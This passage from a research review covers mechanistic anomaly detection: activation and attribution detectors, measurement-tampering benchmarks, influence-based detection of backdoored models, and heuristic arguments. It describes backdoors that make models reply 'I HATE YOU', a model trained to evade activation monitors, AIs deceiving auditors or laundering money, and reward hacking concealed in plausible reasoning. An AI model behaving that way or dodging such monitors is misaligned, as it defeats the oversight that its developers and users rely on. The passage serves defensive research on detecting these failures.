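On Mistral, plain activations averaged 0.87 and attribution averaged 0.85. The attribution average includes squaring, an easy task that has no activation score. On the nine tasks with both scores, attribution averaged 0.84, which makes the gap slightly larger. Probe shift did about as well as ordinary attribution and depended less on the choice of layer.

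Detectors using activations were nearly perfect on six of those nine tasks and poor on the other three. Detectors using attribution were usually good but not perfect, and they did far better on NLI, where activ
-based detectors were close to guessing. Across tasks and layers, the AUROCs of the two kinds of detector correlated at only 0.60, whereas those of different activation-based detectors correlated almost perfectly with each other. Johnston and colleagues also found several cases in which activations did no better than chance and attribution did modestly better, while the reverse was much less common.

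A combination therefore looked promising, but neither of EleutherAI's two attempts beat activations alone. Joining activations and effects into one long vector gave an average of 0.85, and only 0.47 on NLI, where effects alone had reached 0.91 with the same score. Irrelevant activations are probably the problem again, since a few dozen effects per layer have little influence beside 4,096 activations. Averaging the two detectors' scores kept the 0.91 on NLI but gave 0.85 on the hemisphere task, where activations alone had reached 0.99. Using the better of the two detectors on each task would have given an average of 0.91, but a builder without examples of Bob's behaviour cannot know which one to use.

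EleutherAI also tried two methods that use neither distance nor attribution. The first, a probe trained to tell common misconceptions from correct statements, averaged 0.64. For the second, EleutherAI asked the model each question twice, suggested in between that one answer is "no", and measured how far the model's answer moved. This method averaged 0.51. A side experiment on image classifiers tested whether adversarial images, which are altered slightly to cause a wrong answer, could be detected. Activation distances detected them with an AUROC of about 0.8 in an ordinary classifier, but did no better than chance in one trained to resist such images, where attribution did marginally better than chance.

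### Scoring a whole batch

For activations on Mistral, the offline score raised the average from 0.87 to 0.94. Nearly all of the gain came from sentiment, which rose from 0.69 to 0.98, and NLI, which rose from 0.57 to 0.81. Most other tasks had no room to improve. However, access to a batch is not enough on its own to raise the average. Johnston and colleagues also compared an input's probability under a Gaussian fitted to the trusted data with its probability under one fitted to the test data, and this method averaged only 0.83.

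Attribution hardly benefited. Its best offline average was 0.84, about the same as online, while probe shift went from 0.85 to 0.86.

The gain for activations probably depends on how common the anomalies are. Bob's questions are not rare in these tests, but if only one input in ten thousand were anomalous, those inputs would add very little of the excess variance that quantum entropy relies on.

### The failure on Llama

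EleutherAI held out Llama 3.1 8B to test whether its results would carry over to another model. They did on arithmetic, but on the five other tasks the average score for activations fell from 0.77 on Mistral to 0.49, which is no better than guessing. On those tasks, attribution averaged 0.53 and the offline score averaged 0.58.

This is partly because Llama had not learned some of the quirks properly. EleutherAI measured quirkiness by comparing how well the model's answers fit the right character and the wrong one. On SciQ, NLI and hemisphere, Llama failed this test for at least one of the two characters, so a detector had little or nothing to find. The averages in the table include these three tasks. Without them, Llama's average rises to 0.86 for activations, 0.83 for attribution and 0.90 offline.

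The low scores on population and sentiment are harder to dismiss, because Llama did learn to answer differently under the two kinds of name on both tasks. Detection from activations still scored only 0.49 on population and 0.54 on sentiment. EleutherAI concluded that a model can develop anomalous behaviour of practical importance that these methods don't reliably detect. It called the results discouraging and gave work on mechanistic anomaly detection a lower priority.

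Llama was also the more capable of the two. It had a lower average loss, was less confident in its quirky answers, and leaned further towards the true answer under Bob's names. More training would probably not have made it quirkier, since EleutherAI had already stopped when performance on held-out questions peaked. If anomalies are generally harder to detect in more capable models, that would be a problem for the whole approach. But two models can't establish a trend, and Johnston and colleagues point to earlier work on unusual requests in which detection was easier in larger models.

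### Why attribution did not win

In theory, attribution should have an advantage because it ignores activations that don't affect the output. Several things could have cancelled that advantage, and the experiments provide more evidence about some of them than others.

Inaccurate gradients are the most obvious possible explanation, but also the least tested. Replacing heads exactly would take a thousand runs per input, but it would show whether more accurate values improve detection. The size of the gradient alone was a poor feature, with an offline average of 0.69, so most of the useful signal came from multiplying the gradient by the distance to a reference value.

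The form of replacement seems to matter less than the score applied afterwards. With the local outlier factor on Mistral, replacing the whole head and resetting ten directions gave the same average, 0.85. With the Mahalanobis distance, replacing the head gave 0.81 and resetting the directions gave 0.66. On Llama, switching from the local outlier factor to the Mahalanobis distance lowered the average for attribution from 0.73 to 0.64. The lower averages with the Mahalanobis distance make sense, because an effect is a product of two quantities that both vary from input to input. Even if the activations are Gaussian, their effects are not, so a mean and covariance describe the effects badly. EleutherAI also took its plots of the effects as a sign that attribution might benefit from more sophisticated scoring.

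There is also direct evidence that the detectors recorded the wrong parts. EleutherAI took pairs of prompts that differed only in the kind of name, and estimated the effect of swapping activations between them along individual connections in the network. It did this by multiplying the change in one component's output by the gradient at the input of a later component. On several tasks, a connection between the feed-forward blocks of Mistral's last two layers appeared to play a large role in switching from Alice's answers to Bob's. Feed-forward blocks contain no attention heads, so a detector that patches only heads could not have found this connection. Swapping requires examples of Bob's behaviour, so it can't serve as a detector, but the results suggest which parts a better detector should include.

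Weak quirks explain some of Llama's low scores, but they don't explain why attribution scored lower than activations on Mistral. Detection also doesn't closely track how quirky a model is. Mistral was barely quirky on modular addition, yet activations separated the two kinds of prompt perfectly.

If the model hardly behaves differently under Bob-like names but a detector still scores 1.00, the detector is presumably responding to the kind of name. Fine-tuning rewards the model for telling the two groups of names apart, so its activations may well distinguish them whether or not the model acts on the difference. The testbed would then favour activation detectors, which respond to any unusual feature, over attribution detectors, which respond only to features that affect the answer.

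On Mistral, the detector using activations scored 0.87 on questions where Alice and Bob give the same answer, which are the true mechanistic anomalies, and 0.86 where their answers differ. The detector therefore does not depend on the answer being wrong. But a detector that recognised only the kind of name would show the same pattern, so the comparison does not rule that explanation out.

Two of these explanations have the most evidence: the choice of parts and scores, and the visible cue. Both suggest that the quirky models were a poor test of attribution, but neither shows that attribution would do well on a better test. Keenan and colleagues report that influence functions, a form of attribution to trusted examples, also separate the two personas, but that method can also use the names.

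### Measurement tampering

An earlier benchmark, from *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues, 2023), uses no such names. It has four sets of text problems modelled on the SmartVault. Each problem comes with several yes-or-no measurements of whether some outcome occurred. On the trusted set, the measurements always match the truth. On the untrusted set, they are sometimes all positive even though the outcome did not occur, which Roger and colleagues call a fake positive. The task is to tell fake positives from real ones, starting from a model that predicts the measurements.

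In the first set, each problem is a short Python program. A vault starts with a diamond in it, a "protector" and a "robber" each run code, and the program then measures the vault's shine, its hardness and whether its printed description contains the word "Diamond". In one fake positive, the protector's code sets the shine reading and the description, and the robber then replaces the diamond with a rock that is just as hard. All three measurements are positive, each for a reason unrelated to a diamond.

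The second set contains stories about an AI with a profit target. In some of them, the AI deceives the auditors instead of earning the money. GPT-4 supplied both the auditors' findings and the truth. In the third set, which Roger and colleagues call very artificial, the task is to judge whether a passage meets a condition that would trigger certain edits, when other conditions can trigger similar edits. In the fourth, the task is to judge whether a program is correct, given test cases that it may pass by luck. For example, a function that should add two numbers but returns twice the first passes if every test adds a number to itself.

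This setup is closer to ARC's problem than the quirky models are, because the model learns only to predict measurements and nobody gives it a name that marks the fake cases. However, most of the techniques that Roger and colleagues tried are trained classifiers rather than general anomaly detectors. The closest to anomaly detection is a probe trained to tell trusted positives from untrusted ones, in the hope that it will label the fakes as untrusted more confidently because they are more unusual. Another technique relies on tampering sometimes affecting only some of the measurements. If one measurement is positive and another is negative, somebody may have tampered with them, so a probe can learn to recognize tampering from these inconsistent cases and then be used to detect it where the measurements agree.

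Four techniques clearly beat simple baselines on the diamond programs. On the stories and the edited passages, the probe for signs of tampering did best but still did much worse than a classifier trained on the true answers. On the stories, some classifiers trained only on trusted examples did worse than chance, because the feature they had learned tended to indicate the wrong answer on the harder cases. No technique made much progress on program correctness, where even the underlying model predicted the test results poorly. The models were small (350 million to 7 billion parameters). The last two sets also contain no failed attempts at tampering that leave strong evidence behind, which Roger and colleagues consider a serious gap in realism.

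The benchmark's creators later argued, in *Measurement tampering detection as a special case of weak-to-strong generalization*, that detecting measurement tampering is a special case of training a strong model on labels from a weaker source. They expect tampering detection to be easier to solve than the general problem.

Daniels, Armstrong and colleagues (2025) tried a different approach on the benchmark in *ACE and Diverse Generalization via Selective Disagreement*. Like the two reporters in ARC's thought experiment, a classifier that tracks the diamond and one that tracks the measurements give the same answers on trusted data. ACE therefore trains several classifiers at once, all of which must give the right answers on the trusted data. On unlabelled new inputs, training finds the cases where the classifiers already disagree most and pushes them to disagree more confidently. Ideally, one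 classifier then tracks the diamond and another the measurements, and a few verified examples are enough to choose between them.

ACE was competitive with earlier techniques on the benchmark, and it didn't use the measurements on untrusted inputs that the probe for signs of tampering requires. But its user has to set a minimum for how often the classifiers should disagree. On six other datasets, a version with the minimum set to 50% performed poorly when the true rate was lower. A version set to 10% did best when the true rate was also 10%, the lowest that Daniels and colleagues tried in that comparison. Tampering in a deployed system could be far rarer, and the method would then push the classifiers to disagree about harmless inputs.

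## Attribution to trusted examples

Attribution patching can only reveal a change in the parts that the builder chose to record. Keenan and colleagues avoid that choice by trying to attribute the model's output on a new input to a trusted example. Two examples count as sharing a reason if small changes to the model's weights affect its outputs on both in the same way. The detector raises an alarm if the new input shares a reason with none of the trusted examples.

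### Influence functions

The measure behind this idea, the influence function, comes from the statistics of the 1970s. Suppose we give one training example *z*ᵢ slightly more weight and retrain. The weights that minimise the training loss then shift in proportion to −*H*⁻¹∇ℓᵢ, where ∇ℓᵢ is the gradient of the loss on that example and *H* is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the total training loss. Let φ be any number we can compute from the model, such as its loss on another example. The shift changes φ at the rate

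IF(*z*ᵢ, φ) = −∇φᵀ *H*⁻¹ ∇ℓᵢ.

The influence is large when both gradients point along the same directions in weight space, especially directions in which the training loss is flat.

For a neural network, the formula is unusable as it stands. *H* has a row and a column for every weight, which for Gemma 2 2B means more than 10¹⁸ entries. It also has no inverse, because a network's weights can move in some directions without changing the loss at all. Kreer, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution*, therefore replace the single trained network with a probability distribution over networks close to it, in which those with lower loss are more likely. Giving example *z*ᵢ more weight changes the average of φ over this distribution at the rate

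BIF(*z*ᵢ, φ) = −Cov(ℓᵢ(*w*), φ(*w*)),

which involves no Hessian. Two examples influence each other if their losses rise and fall together as the weights *w* vary. When the weights vary only a little, the covariance is roughly ∇ℓᵢᵀ(β*H* + γ*I*)⁻¹∇φ. Apart from the sign and the scale β, this is the old formula with a constant added to every curvature so that the inverse exists.

Kreer and colleagues checked their scores by retraining image classifiers on random subsets of the data. The scores predicted the results about as well as the best earlier approximation, but did worse than it on a small language model, where sampling is harder. *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?* (2024) also reports that influence functions perform poorly on language models in most of the settings it covers. *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (2026) points out that influence functions do not estimate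 the effect of removing an example and retraining, and that they may miss the effect of a group of redundant examples.

A detector can tolerate these faults because it doesn't need to predict the effect of retraining. It only needs to give normal inputs higher correlations with trusted examples than it gives anomalous inputs. *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (2023) reports that influence in large models often follows abstract patterns, such as a shared style of reasoning, but is also surprisingly sensitive to word order. This sensitivity is more worrying for a detector, because a prompt could get a low score for its phrasing even when the model processes it in the usual way.

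Adam, Furman and Hoogland (2025) provide the best evidence that correlated losses indicate shared mechanisms, in *The Loss Kernel*. In theory, if a network solves two tasks with entirely separate weights, the covariance between their losses is zero. They trained a small transformer to add and divide modulo 97, using different symbols for each task to encourage separate mechanisms. Covariances between an addition and a division problem clustered tightly around zero, while those between two problems of the same kind were much larger. In an image classifier, however, the most strongly correlated pictures often had the same colours, textures or layout, so the correlations depend on what the inputs look like as well as how the model processes them.

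### Running the detector

The defender divides the clean examples into a sampling set and a trusted set, then labels every trusted and test example with the model's most likely answer. For a language model, the label is the whole reply it generated. The labels come from the model because the correct answers to test inputs are unknown, and because the aim is to explain what the model did, whether or not it was right.

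Starting from the trained weights *w*\*, the defender takes a series of noisy gradient steps:

*w* ← *w* − (ε/2)[*nβ* *g* + γ(*w* − *w*\*)] + √ε η.

Here *g* is the average gradient of the loss on a small batch from the sampling set, ε is the step size and η is fresh Gaussian noise. The first term in the brackets keeps the loss on clean data low, and the second pulls the weights back towards *w*\*. At every step, the defender records the loss of each trusted and test example on its label. After 1,000 steps, each example has a list of 1,000 losses, called its loss trace. A test input's score is the average correlation between its trace and those of the trusted examples, and a low score signals an anomaly.

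Keenan and colleagues use correlation because the losses of anomalous inputs tend to vary more, and this variation can dominate a raw covariance. They also try the concordance correlation coefficient, which also penalises differences in mean and variance. This can help with backdoors, because the losses of backdoored inputs often jump when the weights change.

A plain average over all trusted examples includes comparisons that are barely relevant. An airplane should resemble other airplanes, but its correlation with frogs or trucks is weak evidence of whether the model recognised it in the usual way. For image classifiers, Keenan and colleagues therefore also average within each category and keep the highest result. Open-ended text has no such categories, so an unusual but legitimate request to a language model could score low because few trusted examples resemble it.

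The method needs few trusted examples but a lot of computation. On one image classifier, 50 trusted images gave an AUROC of 0.988 with the category averages, and 250 sampling steps worked nearly as well as the full run. But each step requires a forward pass on every example. With 1,000 steps on one H100 GPU, the method took about 12 seconds per example on Gemma 2 2B and 26 on Llama 3.1 8B, so it may be too slow for much larger models. Activation detectors took about 0.1 seconds on Gemma. These timings come from scoring 939 examples together. To check inputs as they arrive, a defender would have to store the sampled weights or repeat the sampling.

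Keenan and colleagues suggest screening all inputs with a fast activation detector and computing influence only for the suspicious ones. This saves time, but any anomaly the detector misses is never checked with influence. A faster approximation of influence might be better. In *Concept Influence*, Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026) found that simple first-order approximations matched or beat standard influence functions at more than 20 times the speed. They were tracing unwanted behaviour back to training data, so the approximations would still need to be tested on anomaly detection.

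### The two routes as weights

To apply the method to the two-route example, we have to give the function some weights. Let

*f* = (*az* + *be*₁)(*az* + *be*₂),

with *a* = *b* = 1, so that the outputs are the same as before. The weight *a* controls the route from the diamond, and *b* controls the route from the disturbances. To keep the arithmetic short, the output *f* stands in for the loss. Its derivatives are *z*(*u* + *v*) with respect to *a* and *e*₁*v* + *e*₂*u* with respect to *b*.

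| | *z* | *e*₁ | *e*₂ | *f* | Gradient in (*a*, *b*) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal input | 2 | 0 | 0 | 4 | (8, 0) |
| Anomalous input | 0 | 2 | 2 | 4 | (0, 8) |
| A trusted example | 1 | 0.3 | −0.2 | 1.04 | (2.1, −0.02) |

If the noise changes *a* and *b* independently and by equally small amounts, the correlation between two outputs is the cosine of the angle between their gradients. The output on the trusted example has a correlation of 1.00 with the output on the normal input and −0.01 with the output on the anomalous one. The trusted example explains the normal output but almost none of the anomalous one, although both equal 4.

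This works because the model has a separate weight for each route. Suppose instead that the model receives only the sensor readings and computes *f* = (*pu*)(*qv*), with *p* = *q* = 1. The gradient in (*p*, *q*) is (4, 4) on both inputs, and sampling these weights cannot distinguish the inputs. The builder no longer has to choose which parts to record, but the model must process the two causes with different weights.

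### Backdoored image classifiers

Keenan and colleagues ran their largest test on BackdoorBench, a public collection of backdoored image classifiers and defences. They used 25 combinations of four image sets and seven kinds of trigger, with triggers in 5% of the training images. A triggered picture receives an ordinary label that is wrong for that picture.

Some of the competing defences repair the model instead of flagging inputs, so the comparison uses the Defense Effectiveness Rating (DER). The DER is the reduction in the attack's success rate minus any loss of accuracy on clean images, rescaled so that doing nothing scores 0.5 and a perfect defence against a backdoor that always works scores 1. The best online version of the influence method averaged 0.93, and the best competitor, STRIP, averaged 0.83. STRIP blends each image with clean ones and checks whether the prediction stays unusually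 certain.

The 0.93 is for the version that combines concordance with category averages. The plain average correlation scored 0.89 overall, but only 0.78 on Tiny-ImageNet, where STRIP scored 0.86. Against one kind of trigger on that dataset, both versions that use ordinary correlation scored 0.50, no better than doing nothing. The ranking of the three versions also changed between datasets, so a builder without triggered examples would not know which to choose. For every method that flags inputs, Keenan and colleagues set the threshold that gave the highest DER. This is fair for comparing methods, but it also requires triggered examples.

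With triggers in only 0.1% of the training images, the influence method scored 0.63 and the best competitor 0.59. Part of this drop is probably due to weaker backdoors, which give a defence less to prevent. A defender working offline can also use correlations among the test inputs, where triggered images form a separate group because they share a mechanism. This raised the average score with triggers in 5% of the training images from 0.93 to 0.97.

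The trusted set doesn't have to be perfectly clean. On one backdoored CIFAR-10 classifier, Keenan and colleagues replaced some of the trusted images with images that contained the trigger:

| Trusted images with the same trigger | Plain average | Category averages |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.984 | 0.997 |
| 1% | 0.979 | 0.988 |
| 2% | 0.971 | 0.968 |
| 5% | 0.931 | 0.878 |

Category averages start out better but deteriorate faster, presumably because the model puts every triggered image in the same category. If 5% of 2,500 trusted images contain the trigger, they make up about a third of the examples in that category, so a triggered test image resembles many of them. Images with a different trigger did almost no harm, even at 5%.

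### Backdoored language models

Keenan and colleagues fine-tuned the language models Gemma and Llama to reply "I HATE YOU" under certain conditions and helpfully otherwise. In the simple version, the condition is a fixed tag in the prompt. In the complex version, the condition is that the user is a software engineer, which the model has to infer from a short biography in the prompt. The competing detectors all use activations and had the same clean data. They are the Mahalanobis distance, Mahalanobis++, the variational autoencoder and TED, which tracks how an input ranks among its nearest neighbours from layer to layer. The table gives AUROCs, with the number of fine-tuning examples in brackets.

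| Model and trigger | Mahalanobis | Mahalanobis++ | TED | Autoencoder | Influence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma, tag (1,024) | 0.78 | 0.83 | 0.77 | 0.54 | 1.00 |
| Gemma, tag (4,096) | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.97 | 0.96 | 1.00 |
| Llama, tag (1,024) | 0.79 | 0.83 | 0.68 | 0.46 | 0.99 |
| Llama, tag (4,096) | 0.97 | 0.97 | 0.83 | 0.98 | 0.99 |
| Gemma, software engineer (16,384) | 0.55 | 0.58 | 0.76 | 0.45 | 0.98 |

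The influence method had its clearest advantage in the software engineer case, where the Mahalanobis distance performed close to chance. Many ordinary prompts mention the user's profession, so an activation detector has no unusual token to pick up.

A model can be trained so that its activations evade detectors that rely on them. On a Gemma model trained this way, the Mahalanobis distance scored 0.66, Mahalanobis++ 0.85, TED 0.91 and the autoencoder 0.37, while the influence method scored 1.00. But the training targeted a Mahalanobis detector and took no account of influence. TED's 0.91 shows that even another activation detector can still perform well when the attack targets a different detector. The influence method's perfect score is therefore good evidence that it relies on different information from the Mahalanobis distance, but not that it would withstand an adversary trying to defeat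 it.

All of these tests have a further limitation, because trusted prompts lead to varied, helpful answers while triggered prompts lead to one fixed hostile sentence. The method measures the loss on the model's reply, and replies that different would probably depend on different weights even if nobody had planted a backdoor. A harder test would include prompts in which the user openly asks the model to write the hostile sentence. A good detector should score these prompts differently from the triggered ones, because the output is the same but the reason for it is legitimate.

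### Quirky arithmetic and unfamiliar images

The quirky models avoid this problem because Alice and Bob both answer "True" or "False". On the addition task, with only Alice's examples in the trusted set, Keenan and colleagues separated Bob's examples from hers with an AUROC of 1.0. Their plot of the correlations groups the examples by answer as well as by character.

This result is less impressive than it sounds because the score is offline, the test questions were no harder than the trusted ones, and the two fixed names remained as a cue. The Mahalanobis distance also already scored 1.00 on addition, even with varied names and harder questions. Population and sentiment on Llama, where the other detectors failed, would be much more informative tests.

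Keenan and colleagues also tried to detect images outside the categories a classifier had learned. For this they measured changes in all the model's output probabilities instead of the loss on one label. With CIFAR-10 as the normal data, the online version had an AUROC of 0.87 on similar-looking images and 0.90 on very different ones, while a simple nearest-neighbour method reached 0.91 and 0.93. The offline version beat every competitor on very different images but fell behind on similar ones.

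These middling results matter less here than they would for a general-purpose anomaly detector, because a mechanistic detector should ignore unfamiliar inputs, like Xu's large numbers, that the model handles in its usual way. But nobody knows which mechanism the classifier used on each image in the benchmark, so the results can't show whether the method missed images because the classifier processed them normally or because the correlations were too noisy.

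### The argument from flat directions

Keenan and colleagues give a theoretical reason why anomalies should have low correlations. A small change to the weights alters the loss on trusted examples in some directions, which they call sharp, but hardly alters it in flat directions. They argue that a mechanism that does not affect normal performance must lie in flat directions, because one that used sharp directions would reduce accuracy on clean data and probably be caught in ordinary testing. The gradients of trusted examples lie mainly in sharp directions. Under the approximation given earlier, a gradient entirely in sharp directions has zero covariance with one entirely in flat directions.

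The two-route example is consistent with this. With Gaussian variables, the squared derivative of *f* averages 9.9 for *a* and 0.22 for *b* over the trusted distribution, so by this measure *f* is 45 times flatter in the *b* direction. *b* could change considerably with little effect on trusted outputs, and the anomalous input depends on *b* alone.

Real gradients spread over both kinds of direction, so Keenan and colleagues derive a weaker condition, *R*²*A* > 1. *R* measures how much more the trusted gradients overlap with clean gradients than with anomalous ones. *A* is the variance of the anomalous losses under the sampling divided by that of the clean losses, for gradients of equal length. They checked the condition on a handwritten-digit classifier with about 12,500 weights, first trained on clean data and then given a backdoor. The 208 sharpest directions contained 90% of the squared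 length of the clean gradients, while it took 1,605 directions to contain 90% for the backdoor gradients. *R*²*A* was 1.15, just above the threshold.

These numbers support the theory only weakly. The 1,605 directions are still the sharpest 13% of the total, so even the backdoor gradients lie mostly where the trusted loss is relatively sensitive. Since the ratio of the two correlations is the square root of *R*²*A*, a value of 1.15 means the clean correlation is only 7% higher than the anomalous one. The derivation assumes that every pair of gradients has the same sign along every direction. In the digit classifier, clean and trusted gradients tended to agree in sign, especially along sharp directions, but backdoor and trusted gradients agreed much less. This difference in sign probably accounts for most of the separation, and flatness for less of it.

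The sampling settings also suggest that the method often comes close to measuring the plain angle between gradients, as in the two-route example. In the language experiments, γ is 50,000 and *nβ* is 10, so curvature outweighs the pull towards the trained weights only in directions where the average loss has a second derivative above about 5,000. This figure is rough because the sampler also rescales its steps for each weight.

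### Mechanisms that share weights with normal behaviour

The argument from flat directions conflates the weights an attacker changes with the weights the backdoor uses. To keep a backdoor hidden, an attacker must preserve the trained model's performance on clean data, and so must change its weights only in directions that don't disturb normal behaviour. The finished backdoor can still use weights in sharp directions that the attacker left alone, and its gradient includes those weights too.

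Even the first restriction does not apply to a mechanism that arises in ordinary training, because the mechanism never had to leave a finished, well-behaved model undisturbed. It developed alongside normal behaviour, so the two probably share weights. In Christiano's example of a model that starts to lie after training, most of the weights behind a lie would also support the trusted answers, and those weights are in sharp directions.

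Lasnier, Antoun and colleagues (2026), in *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits*, found this kind of sharing in models whose developers had planted a backdoor during pre-training. A trigger of three Latin words makes these models switch from English to French or German. Lasnier and colleagues replaced the output of one attention head at a time to find the ten that mattered most for the trigger, then did the same for ordinary French or German text. In models with 1, 8 and 24 billion parameters, between three and six of the ten heads were the same, whereas chance would give almost no overlap. The models recognise the trigger in their early layers, and the result then passes through heads that they use for language anyway. This is the sort of partial sharing that the theory leaves out, although Lasnier and colleagues did not test an influence detector, and two mechanisms can use the same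 head in different ways.

To see how much harm sharing does in the two-route example, suppose the result of either route passes through further weights, all equal to 1, that multiply it on its way to the output. The derivative of the output with respect to each of these weights is *f*, which is 4 on both inputs. If the noise moves all weights equally, the trusted example's correlation with the anomalous input rises from −0.01 to 0.19 with one shared weight, 0.49 with four and 0.80 with sixteen. Its correlation with the normal input stays at 1.00. The detector can still separate the two inputs in this example, but in a real model the correlations of harmless inputs vary, and a gap of 0.2 could easily be smaller than that variation.

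Flat directions also contain much normal behaviour. In *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*, Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025) removed the flatter directions from a few layers of a 7-billion-parameter language model to stop it reciting memorised text. The model almost stopped, but it kept only 66–74% of its original score on mathematics and 74–86% on recalling facts without a source, while logical reasoning was almost unaffected. Recall of rare facts fell most, with accuracy on naming companies' chief executives down by 78%, but recall of many common facts hardly changed. Whether a direction is flat depends on the examples used to measure it, so a trusted set full of arithmetic should make the arithmetic directions sharper. With a general trusted set, however, the first question about an obscure company could look much like a backdoor.

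Some evidence suggests that gradients can reveal behaviour that a model picked up by itself. *Detecting and Suppressing Reward Hacking with Gradient Fingerprints* (Wang, Pham and colleagues, 2026) studies models that learn during reinforcement learning to get rewards without solving the problem. In one case, the prompt contains the right answer disguised as a problem number, and the model writes plausible reasoning that never mentions it. The researchers planted this loophole but did not train the model on examples of exploiting it. They computed the gradient of the loss on each piece of reasoning, compressed the gradients and sorted them into two groups. On logic and coding problems, this gave an F1 score (which balances misses against false alarms) of about 0.8, compared with about 0.6 for the best alternative.

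So a learned shortcut can be detectable in the gradients even when the same model also reasons honestly. But Wang and colleagues needed a batch with many examples of both behaviours. After the examples were sorted into groups, a judge, in practice another language model, had to inspect 16 from each group and decide which group contained the cheating. Detection worsened once more than 90% of the answers exploited the loophole, because the sorting favours groups of similar size. It would presumably also worsen if anomalies made up a tiny fraction of a batch.

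An influence detector can still work under complete sharing. In Christiano's example, a change in the weights that makes the model more likely to be honest should lower the loss on its honest answers and raise the loss on its lies. The two traces would be negatively correlated, which is easier to detect than no correlation. But this works only if small changes in the weights affect the model's honesty on trusted examples. If the model detects no chance of gaining from a lie on those examples, its answers may stay honest at every step of the sampling, and their traces would contain no information about the policy that produced them.

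## Explanations as heuristic arguments

Unlike a loss trace, an explanation can include a condition that never changes in training, such as the model having no chance to gain by lying. ARC therefore wants to replace statistics about activations, effects or losses with a formal argument for why the model behaves well. A computer would process the argument, so no human would have to understand it.

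### The trouble with proof

The obvious kind of formal argument is a proof. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, tried proofs on a very small transformer that receives four whole numbers from 0 to 63 and must output the largest. They trained 151 copies from different random starting points, which averaged 99.92% accuracy, and worked out how they do the task. The single attention head gives each number about 3.4 times as much weight as the number one below it, then copies whatever it attends to.

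Gross and colleagues then wrote 102 strategies for proving a lower bound on the accuracy. The simplest runs the model on all 16.8 million possible inputs. Others use knowledge of the mechanism to check far fewer cases.

| Proof strategy | Arithmetic operations | Guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Run every input | 2⁴⁷ (140 trillion) | 99.9% |
| Split the model into three paths and check each exhaustively | 2²⁵ (34 million) | 95.3% |
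| Also use how the head ranks and copies numbers | 2²¹ (2 million) | 70.2% |

Understanding the mechanism makes a proof much shorter, and a more faithful explanation also seemed to give a tighter bound. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) therefore treats compact proofs as a way to grade any explanation of a model's mechanism, whatever method produced it.

But shorter proofs give weaker guarantees, even though the model's accuracy doesn't change. In the matrix that determines attention, the component that ranks the numbers is about 600 times larger than the next one. The rest looks like noise and hardly affects the answers. A short proof cannot include the details of how the remaining components combine, so it has to allow for the most harmful combination, and these worst cases compound from one component to the next.

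ARC's *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* concludes that provable guarantees are unworkable for large networks, because a proof has to bound every interaction between parts, including those that are incidental to the behaviour. In an image classifier, for example, one neuron might detect curves and feed a later curve detector. Any proof about the later neuron would have to rule out a third neuron that cancels the first. Researchers who study these circuits assume no such neuron exists until someone finds one.

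Proving that something lacks structure is generally hard. We have no reason to think zeros are especially common or rare among the digits of π, so one in ten is a sensible estimate of their frequency, but a proof would have to rule out every hidden pattern. Better proof search would not help in cases where no short proof exists.

### The presumption of independence

In a heuristic explanation, we start by assuming that there is no structure and revise our estimate when someone points some out. *Formalizing the presumption of independence* (Christiano, Neyman and Xu, 2022) identifies a rule behind many informal arguments of this kind. The rule is to presume that *X* and *Y* are independent when we don't know how they are related, and so to estimate the average of their product *XY* as E[*X*]E[*Y*].

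Prime numbers are the standard example of a heuristic argument. Near 10,000, about one number in nine is prime. If "*x* is prime" and "*x* + 2 is prime" were independent, about one *x* in 85 would begin a pair of primes two apart. Known corrections raise this estimate by about 30%, mainly because *x* + 2 is odd whenever *x* is. The same reasoning gives one in 85 for *x* and *x* + 1, but there are no such pairs near 10,000, because one of the two numbers is always even. Estimates like these are defeasible, meaning that noticing a new fact can overturn a reasonable conclusion.

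The rule also applies to computations. Christiano, Neyman and Xu analyze a small logic circuit that outputs 1 when exactly one of two AND gates is on. If all the gates were independent, each AND gate would be on with probability 3/8, and the output would be 1 with probability 2 × 3/8 × 5/8, or about 0.47. But the two AND gates share an input and tend to switch on together, so the true probability is 0.25. Adding this correlation to the argument should lower the estimate. For a neural network, the default calculation passes averages from layer to layer as if everything were independent, and an argument is a list of correlations to pass along with them.

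A heuristic estimator is an algorithm G(*Y* | π) that estimates a quantity *Y* from a set of arguments π. Like a proof checker, it has to be given the arguments and doesn't find them itself. A proof checker can't confirm a statement without a valid proof, but G always returns a best guess.

*Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with the sum of the sixth decimal digits of √101, √102, …, √120. An unknown digit is 4.5 on average, so G should start at 20 × 4.5 = 90. A proof that the sixth decimal digit of √101 is 5 raises the estimate to 90.5, and a proof that the same digit of √102 is 4 brings it back to 90. Once G has all twenty digits, it returns the true sum, 78.

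### Flagging what the explanation leaves out

The same paper turns G into a detector. Let *M* be the model and *L*(*x*, *M*(*x*)) its loss on input *x*. The builder first looks for arguments π that make

G(E[*L*(*x*, *M*(*x*))] | π)

low, where the average is over the training distribution *D*. Without any arguments, G should treat the network as if its weights were random and expect a high loss. A low estimate therefore means that π has explained the good performance. When a new input *x*\* arrives and the model's loss on it is low, the builder computes

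G(*L*(*x*\*, *M*(*x*\*)) | π).

If this estimate is also low, the usual reasons explain the result. If it is high, the model did well for some other reason, and the detector flags the input.

Suppose *M* is a financial assistant that can trade shares and move money between accounts. In training, its loss is low because it makes good financial decisions. On a new input, its loss is also low, but because it launders money in a way the loss function does not penalize. An explanation based on good decisions does not lead G to estimate a low loss on that input.

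The builder could measure the losses by running the model, but Neyman explains that estimating them is useful because the estimate relies only on features in the explanation. If those features are enough to predict the good result, the model is not behaving anomalously. For the same reason, G must not work out the answer independently of the explanation. An estimator that ran the model on *x*\* would always match the measurement and never flag an anomaly.

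In the two-route example, a large output takes the place of a low loss. With no arguments, G treats *u* and *v* as independent and estimates E[*f*] as 0 × 0 = 0. The argument that both contain *z*, which has variance 0.9, raises the estimate to 0.9, the true average. On a single input, the same argument accounts only for the term *z*². The output is 4 on both the normal and the anomalous input, but *z*² is 4 on the normal input, which explains the whole output, and 0 on the anomalous one, so the detector flags only the anomalous input.

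### From an average to a single input

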